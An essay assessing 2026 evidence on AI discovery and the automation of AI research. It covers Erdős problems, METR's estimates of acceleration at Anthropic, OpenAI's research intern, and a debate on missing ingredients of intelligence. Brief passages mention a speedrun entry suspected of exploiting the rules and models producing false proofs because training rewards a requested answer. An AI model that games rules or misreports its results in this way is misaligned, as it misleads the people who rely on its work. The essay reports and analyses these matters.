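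Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only ones whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so nobody had to judge the answer. It had no human help or internet access, but it could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

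A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test counted Astra's spending against the budget at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra paced its work by a budget display that overstated how much money it had left.

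They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems.

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the largest of n numbers be if every subset has a different sum? | Disproof of Erdős's conjecture | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is very nearly two-colourable? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
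| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a set of numbers have many different prime factors between them? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can forbidding a suitable pattern make the maximum number of links grow at any given fractional rate? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. He was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, or 3, 5, 6 and 7, where the largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best human construction had got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that you can make the fraction as small as you like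 if n is large enough.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, which is perhaps two months of a junior mathematician's salary. Many mathematicians had worked far longer than that on most of these problems. For the problems it can solve, Astra meets the standard of costing no more than a good human group would. But Astra also completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other problems, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them, so the extra spending did not help with most of the list.

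Requiring Lean probably makes the scores too low, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it. The translation can be very long, as with the 1.2 million lines for the unit distance proof. The choice of problems also reflects Bloom's taste; seven, for example, concern a single type of set.

These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed the list before that release, so OpenAI could not have chosen the problems to suit its model.

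A separate project, First Proof, comes close to testing whether a model can reach an idea without copying it. It uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose proofs are unpublished. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of them. These problems were probably easier than Bloom's, but each had a short written proof, so a system couldn't have failed because the problem was impossible.

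### Outside mathematics

Mathematics suits language models unusually well. The critic Gary Marcus praised the August results but warned that they do not show that the models can reason about science in general, because mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, which cancer research lacks.

The most prominent claim in natural science is much harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If this account is right, Claude may have contributed an important step, but it started from four years of the group's laboratory work. The case fails the working definition on human help and probably on data. A fair test would have to separate what Claude inferred from what the group told it.

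### Has discovery sped up?

If AI systems now make discoveries easily, the overall pace of discovery should be rising. In August 2026, METR collected public records from many fields to check whether the pace had changed around January.

It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a program, had sharply accelerated. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of these. The Firefox browser had 210 and 342 over the same periods, with a smaller share credited to AI. The number of flaws that attackers actually use has grown much more slowly. In one company's data, it rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all vulnerabilities. This could mean that many of the new finds matter little, though attackers sometimes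 take months or years to use a flaw.

METR found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, though the change is hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of papers is weak evidence of their value. Lists of open problems are better evidence. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In about the first seven months of 2026, they solved two more and half of another, using AI in two of these three cases. These are small numbers. METR's note came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts, so it probably understates the change.

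METR found no clear acceleration in progress on making algorithms faster. One of the seven records it examined is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on given hardware. Between 2019 and 2026, the time fell by a factor of about 700. AI is credited in five of the improvements, which together account for a fairly small share of the total speedup. However, progress picked up in September 2025, and some contestants may have used AI without reporting it.

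In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants compete to find the fastest way to train a program to recognise small pictures, using one chip. The company Hiverge used its AI system to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a typical improvement for the contest. Someone has since claimed 1.828 seconds with Claude Fable, but the organisers have not accepted the entry, and there are doubts about whether it exploits the rules. The only measurable gain the chess engine Stockfish has had from AI contributions is one speed improvement of 0.6%.

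METR finds this puzzling, since TTT-Discover had set records on several optimisation problems for a few hundred dollars each. It suggests four possible reasons for the difference between fields: people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, models may be better suited to some kinds of problem, companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and some of the data may be too poor to show an acceleration. METR also warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so mistakes probably remain.

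Secrecy could easily explain a lack of public progress in training language models, because a faster method is worth a lot to the company that has it. Anthropic has also limited how far the public version of Fable 5 will help with such work. But secrecy is a poor explanation for a lack of progress on Stockfish, whose code is public and has little commercial value. Either few people have seriously tried to improve it with AI, or thirteen years of steady improvement have left only gains that are hard for anyone to find.

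### Which clauses do these cases meet?

The mathematical cases clearly meet the clause on new discoveries. They also meet the clause on algorithms, because a company can copy the model to as many machines as it likes, though outsiders can't yet test unreleased models.

Adaptability is less clear. The same model, unchanged between problems, has produced results in number theory, graph theory and the study of fluids, a much broader range than AlphaZero or AlphaFold could handle. But it was first trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and it does not appear to keep what it learns from solving a problem. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, using what Bloom and Adamczewski think were three different arguments. Each attempt started from nothing, whereas a mathematician would have remembered the earlier solution.

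The models meet the test of limited resources in money and computing power for some problems, although the work on Navier–Stokes required a budget that few university departments could match. They fail the test in data, because they learn from far more text than any human mathematician does.

Human help has fallen a great deal since 2025. Lean has replaced people in checking each step, and in Epoch's test nobody guided the model while it worked. People still chose the problem in each of these cases, usually one that generations of mathematicians had already identified as worth solving. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

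## How much of the work of improving AI do AI systems do?

People still choose most of the problems in AI research too, but AI companies give more and more of the remaining work to their own models. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, leads 26% of its AI research, and makes its staff twelve times as productive by their own account, while its models improve about twice as fast as they used to. These figures don't conflict, because they measure four different things:

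- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI leads, with a person supervising
- how much faster researchers work than they would without AI
- how much faster AI itself improves

Only the last one measures growth in what the models can do, and it can be small even when the first is very large.

Suppose a project to improve a training method takes ten weeks. The researchers spend three weeks writing code, two deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and five waiting for experiments to run. Then they get an AI that writes 80% of the code. They still have to instruct it and check its work, so coding takes them one week instead of three. The project involves ten tasks, and the AI leads two of them, or 20%. The researchers now do three weeks of work instead of five, so they are about 1.7 times as productive. But the experiments still take five weeks, so the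 project takes eight weeks instead of ten and goes 1.25 times as fast. If half of all AI progress comes from projects like this one and the other half from buying more chips, AI improves about 1.13 times as fast as before.

Even an AI that wrote all the code instantly would only cut the project to seven weeks. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The speedup depends heavily on how long those parts take. If the experiments took one week instead of five, the original AI would cut the project from six weeks to four, making it 1.5 times as fast.

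### Code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production, and is probably slightly low because Anthropic's method of identifying Claude's lines misses some. Other automatic tools produced part of the remaining code.

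The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that faster coding can raise the total amount of code only so far if each project still needs the same amount of other work. For example, if coding used to take half of an engineer's time, making it instant would let the engineer finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

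In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so it probably would not have been done without Claude. The fixes were useful, but they didn't speed up the development of the next model by four years.

Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck to code review, because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes too. Testing this on past code, the company found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its Claude website.

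### Experiments and judgement

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up the training code for a small AI model without introducing errors. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, working on software that Google's engineers had already tuned. The trend across models is more informative, and it shows that Claude has become extremely good at experiments with a fixed goal and a clear score.

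Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. The task was to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

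Anthropic has also tried to measure research taste. It picked out 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time.

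Neither sample gives a fair overall comparison, because Anthropic picked one for bad human decisions and the other for good ones. Together they suggest that Claude would often give a useful second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would abandon many good decisions. The improvement between models is still evidence that their research taste is getting better, although another Claude was the judge.

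### The 26% figure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, set out to track how much of the company's AI research AI does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3 as AI doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and AL4 as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

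By August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require AI to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Written records might also miss the conversations in which people made the important decisions. If these biases stayed constant, they would distort the 26% figure more than the direction of the change. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain without a large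 real increase.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had, by its own measurements, an automated research intern. It also reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but it does mean that the agent often didn't complete tasks of this length on its own.

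eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to each day of human work measures how much the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent spends eight hours on something a person could do in one, it still counts as a full day.

By mid-August, the median user of agents among OpenAI's researchers was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or around $150,000 over a working year. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that they also had far more computing power. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. That fraction probably understates its importance, since a decision about what to study may take one sentence and the code to study it thousands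 of lines.

One of the more convincing signs that AI systems are doing more of the work of improving AI is that researchers at OpenAI seem to be asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams there used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also fallen, and OpenAI doesn't think they have moved to another channel staffed by people.

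The technology writer Ramez Naam is unconvinced, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI says that agents' success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged both whether the agents succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person, and OpenAI's chart leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Flat results could also hide progress if researchers give better agents harder tasks, which OpenAI says they have been doing. Neither side can settle this without testing each new model on the same set of research tasks.

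The companies also answer the broader objection that AI still doesn't do the part that matters. Anthropic argues that big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes mostly from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI with no research taste can still speed up progress a lot by letting each researcher direct far more work. The argument is plausible for the next year or two of language models, but less so if they need a new idea to go much further, which Anthropic accepts is possible.

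### Tests from outside the companies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished NeurIPS research (NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences), so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same way.

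The study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two cases, and newer models have come out since, but the contrast with Anthropic's project on weak supervisors is still informative. Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, and they did better than the human researchers. In the Kirgis study, experts judged the research as a whole, and competent engineering wasn't enough.

METR's time horizons give a longer record. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which METR estimates the model would succeed half the time. METR gets this estimate by fitting a curve to the model's results on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the same curve gives a length of only 27 minutes, so a company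 that needs reliable results can't leave Opus 4.5 to do tasks of nearly five hours unsupervised.

The large gap between the two figures also means the curve is nearly flat, which makes the horizon hard to measure. On the usual S-shaped curve through those two points, doubling the task length from 4 hours 49 minutes lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. So if METR's estimate of the success rate at that length were ten percentage points too low, the true horizon would be twice as long. The test set then had only 14 tasks that took people eight hours or more, so one lucky success would raise the score on those by seven points. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a January 2026 update increased the number of these long tasks to 31.

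Adding long tasks helps only until a model can do most of them. After that, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time is longer than nearly every task in the test set, and METR has to extrapolate. For this reason it gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and treats estimates above that length as unreliable. Harder tasks would fix the problem, but METR would have to pay experts to spend days on each one. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, so even a perfect measurement would be little evidence of how well models do the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

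### How much faster is AI itself improving?

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the speed-up of AI progress from public models or rely on the companies' word. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the main problems was the staff survey, because of its size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR added that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it.

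In September, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure on 5 November. METR's researchers had worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

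The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had recently reported 1.7 in the document for another model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

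Causes other than AI could also explain a faster pace. METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up, which rules out the most obvious alternative. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

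Staff gave much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Even if the twelvefold figure were right, progress could be only twice as fast, for the same reason as in the ten-week project. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

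The estimate may be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models improve fastest on such tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, at Redwood, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

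METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Whether there is such a bottleneck matters for whether the loop could become self-sustaining. METR was not confident in its conclusion, and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work.

### Which thresholds have they reached?

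| Threshold | Status | By whose account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | Not sustained as of September 2026; probably reached by October | Anthropic for September; Ajeya Cotra of METR for October |
| OpenAI's fivefold acceleration | Above METR's range for Anthropic; OpenAI's September post gives no comparable figure | METR, for Anthropic only |
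| OpenAI's automated researcher | Not reached; the goal is March 2028 | OpenAI |
| AI research with no human involvement | Not reached in any area measured | Anthropic |

Cotra compared her METR colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate is almost exactly the twofold pace that the policy specifies, but the confidence interval includes values well below two, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is arguably still undecided. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

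Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and which findings depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the removals by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that stronger evidence of acceleration is less likely to become public.

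KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR used its access to compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. Its report covers only Anthropic. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. OpenAI has pledged to do the same, but its claim to have a research intern still depends on its own measurements.

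## Do today's systems lack an essential ingredient?

METR saw nothing that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year, but a year is a short time. If language models lack some essential part of intelligence, they could keep improving at everything companies train them to do and still stall at work that depends on the missing part. That stall might not be predictable from records of chips, data and test scores.

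In a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in detail that today's systems lack an essential ingredient. At the start, Demski gave about a 50% chance that a general intelligence able to improve itself quickly and without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know what could justify so much confidence.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Benson-Tilsen starts from the premise that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search with very rich feedback. A small genetic change might subtly alter how a person thinks over twenty years, and natural selection acts on the result. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks, so he expects them to find mainly the ideas whose benefits appear quickly.

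His next premise is that a computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he uses this premise against the common intuition that nothing now stands in the way of general intelligence. A bridge stays up because somebody worked out how it would carry the load, not because nobody has noticed a problem with it.

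The last premise is that we lack strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas they need. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models of 2025 did badly on truly new problems and needed far more data than people do. A person with all of a model's knowledge could also do much more with that knowledge.

He concluded that nobody knows much about when general intelligence will arrive, so people should spread their probability over many decades. In the earlier essay, his median estimate was around 2075. In the dialogue, he gave less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current research would produce general intelligence by 2030.

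Demski agreed that general intelligence needs ideas but thought they would be easier to find. He also pointed out that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen accepted this, but replied that to predict completion within a few years, you have to know roughly what remains to be done.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a late date from ignorance. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, the number could be zero or one. Justifying a probability below 4% therefore requires a positive reason to think important ideas are missing and hard to find. Whether there is such a reason depends almost entirely on how we interpret what language models can do.

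### The missing update

Before language models, many people expected that a machine able to hold a fluent conversation would have general intelligence. When such machines arrived, it was natural to conclude that they had a lot of it. Benson-Tilsen thinks people should also have made what he calls the "missing update" and concluded that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Chess was an earlier example, since programs beat the best players without being able to do much else.

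A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a certain model has general intelligence. A model that has it would certainly pass some test, while a model without it would pass with probability q. If the model passes, the probability that it has general intelligence becomes:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × q)

The answer is 84% if q is 1%, but less than 10% if q is 50%. So how strong the evidence from a success is depends on how easily a system could succeed some other way.

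Benson-Tilsen's reason for a high q is that an inference we can make about people doesn't carry over to language models. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, you can safely assume they would recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting and see what follows from changing a definition. Demski found that a model could teach him category theory like an interactive textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked about ideas not in textbooks. He hadn't tried this with the newer reasoning models.

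A sceptic can raise q after every success, concluding each time that the feat never needed general intelligence. No feat would then count as evidence. Demski compared this to the "god of the gaps", in which believers credit God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. The missing update is a sound correction, but sceptics who make it also need to make predictions in advance.

### Demski's replies

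Demski expected continued progress mainly because developers had already raised the limit on their methods twice. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training with evaluators raised it to what a program can check.

Demski also thought combining existing knowledge could take AI a long way. A model that knew everything people have written, and could reliably draw every conclusion that follows from it, would surpass all human experts at answering questions. He considered such a model dangerous even without the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen had in mind. He granted that the models of 2025 were far from this limit, because their proofs of new theorems often contained a hidden error, typically assuming what they were supposed to prove.

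He suspected such failures came from size or training. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so a model might have read the whole internet but be too small to make good use of it. The false proofs might come from training that rewards a model for giving the requested answer even when it should admit it doesn't know.

A listener at an earlier live discussion had objected that fixing one flaw only reveals another. Demski replied that this matters much less for making AI capable than for making it safe. A single failure to control a superintelligence could be fatal, but a researcher whose new training method fails can try again.

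His last reply was that AI doesn't have to be creative to speed up AI research. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take several generations of students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test and combine all the ideas nobody has had time to try, and would learn much faster which of their new ideas work.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the relevant research, but doubted the speedup would be much more than a factor of two. He thought people get the necessary ideas at most a few times in their lives, after long struggle, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He also thought the AI companies were mostly working on something else, so tripling their speed wouldn't help with the relevant research. He compared the trend to carriages drawn by one, two, four and then eight horses, because the vehicles that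 eventually moved enormous loads didn't get their power from more horses.

By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from 50% to about 30%. He had noticed that major changes in training method came only about once every two years. Unless scaling alone was enough, one or two more such changes would have to produce AI capable of major innovation before the money for ever larger training runs ran short, perhaps around 2028.

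They traced much of their disagreement to whether the important parts of thinking are in the training data and learnable by current methods. Benson-Tilsen thinks they mostly aren't, because people publish their conclusions and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. This is a good objection to training on text alone, but a weaker one to training with evaluators, in which a model makes its own false starts and learns which ways of continuing from them work.

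### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years no language model would match the existing ones with 1/300 of the training data. He later thought 1/1,000 or 1/3,000 would have been a better figure, because he had in mind training data equal to about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. If that person has read 3,000 books of 100,000 words each, ten times as much is 3 billion words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, more than 3,500 times as much.

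The BabyLM Challenge tests the question on a small scale by limiting entrants to at most 100 million words of training data. Demski had thought that transformers might be unable to represent human concepts and so have to memorise many separate cases, but he changed his mind when entrants roughly matched GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked what the result proved, since GPT-2 is so much worse than current models. BabyLM is good evidence that language models don't need as much data as they usually use, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work for a model as capable as those of 2026. Demski thought a bigger budget might get the methods to GPT-4's level.

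ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, measures how efficiently a system learns within a task. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, who can solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% at the March launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra reached 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

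This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn unfamiliar things from a little experience. But developers had known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. The score also counts only the actions taken in the game, not the text and practice that came before. Chollet's formula gives less credit for learning quickly to a system with that much preparation. The models have become much more efficient at learning within a task, but the evidence on how much data they need in total, including training, has changed far less.

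### Continual learning

Continual learning means that a system learns from experience after people start using it, and retains what it learns. A new employee who gets a customer's address wrong on Monday usually gets it right on Tuesday, but a language model that corrects a mistake in one conversation may repeat it in the next. In a more striking example, Astra disproved the same Erdős problem six times, starting from scratch each time.

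Developers have partial substitutes for continual learning. A harness can save notes for the model to read later, and the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that managing context well can help enormously. Dario Amodei has suggested that learning within a very long context might provide the benefits of continual learning without changing the weights. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would probably solve the problem satisfactorily in 2026, but the year's discoveries showed no sign that they had.

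The reason may be partly commercial. In a discussion on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader pointed out that each company using such a model would need its own version, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. Another reader argued that continual learning would be of little use without sample efficiency. If a person needs five to ten demonstrations to learn a task, an agent that learns a hundred times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000, and few employers would have the patience to give that many. These are readers' opinions, though the second rests on simple arithmetic.

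Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay lists continual learning among the things people claim are the only ingredient AI still needs. He warns against mistaking one version of an idea for its most powerful form. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but children's play is a far richer way of learning from yourself and others. He thinks a language model in constant training would still be slow to pick up new analogies, form new concepts and rework old ones.

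### Research taste

Research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments, is closely related to sample efficiency, because a researcher with taste needs fewer experiments to find something that works. A company with plenty of chips can do without taste if one idea in twenty is good, because it can test all twenty. But if one in ten thousand is good and each test takes a week on expensive hardware, the company needs somebody who can rule out nearly all of the ideas in advance.

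The most direct measurement is Anthropic's comparison of Claude with the company's own researchers. Claude's taste improved between models but remained unreliable. The agents in the Kirgis study were competent engineers but also fell short as researchers. The public records that METR examined show no sign of a breakthrough in algorithms either.

In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt similarly distinguished between helping you find a lemma in a paper and helping you have a good idea. He doubted that a tool that does only the first speeds up research much. At the time, he thought the models had not really solved any problem that required creativity.

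### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen cares most about whether a system can originate new concepts, which is different from solving hard problems. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues rebuilt algebraic geometry around a new concept, the scheme, which mathematicians then used to prove theorems that had been out of reach. In a February 2026 post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt asked whether a language model could invent the notion of a scheme.

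Demski thought that models could already do a little of this. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, though no training example stated what the function was. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a new label to ideas it already had. That seems right if the function was simple, such as "add five and double the result", since a model trained on ordinary text can already add and multiply.

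There is no good measure of whether today's systems lack an essential ingredient. Benson-Tilsen argues that benchmarks favour short tasks with clear feedback, while a new concept may take years to prove its worth. The best available evidence is the results of 2026, which are mixed. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* calls the results it covers, including the unit distance result, relatively low-hanging fruit because none required an extensive new theory. An expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture would probably have found one, but such experts had no reason to work on it. The article adds that choosing a promising direction and seeing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity.

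The Jacobian counterexample may be another case of this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an assessment that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found it. If so, the model had a good way of narrowing the search, which is evidence of taste, at least in mathematics. But the counterexample uses concepts mathematicians have had for a long time.

### Can scale make up for what is missing?

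Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI progress on LessWrong, accepts that language models lack many mental faculties, above all sample efficiency and continual learning. He thinks scale and AI's other advantages could plausibly compensate for these gaps.

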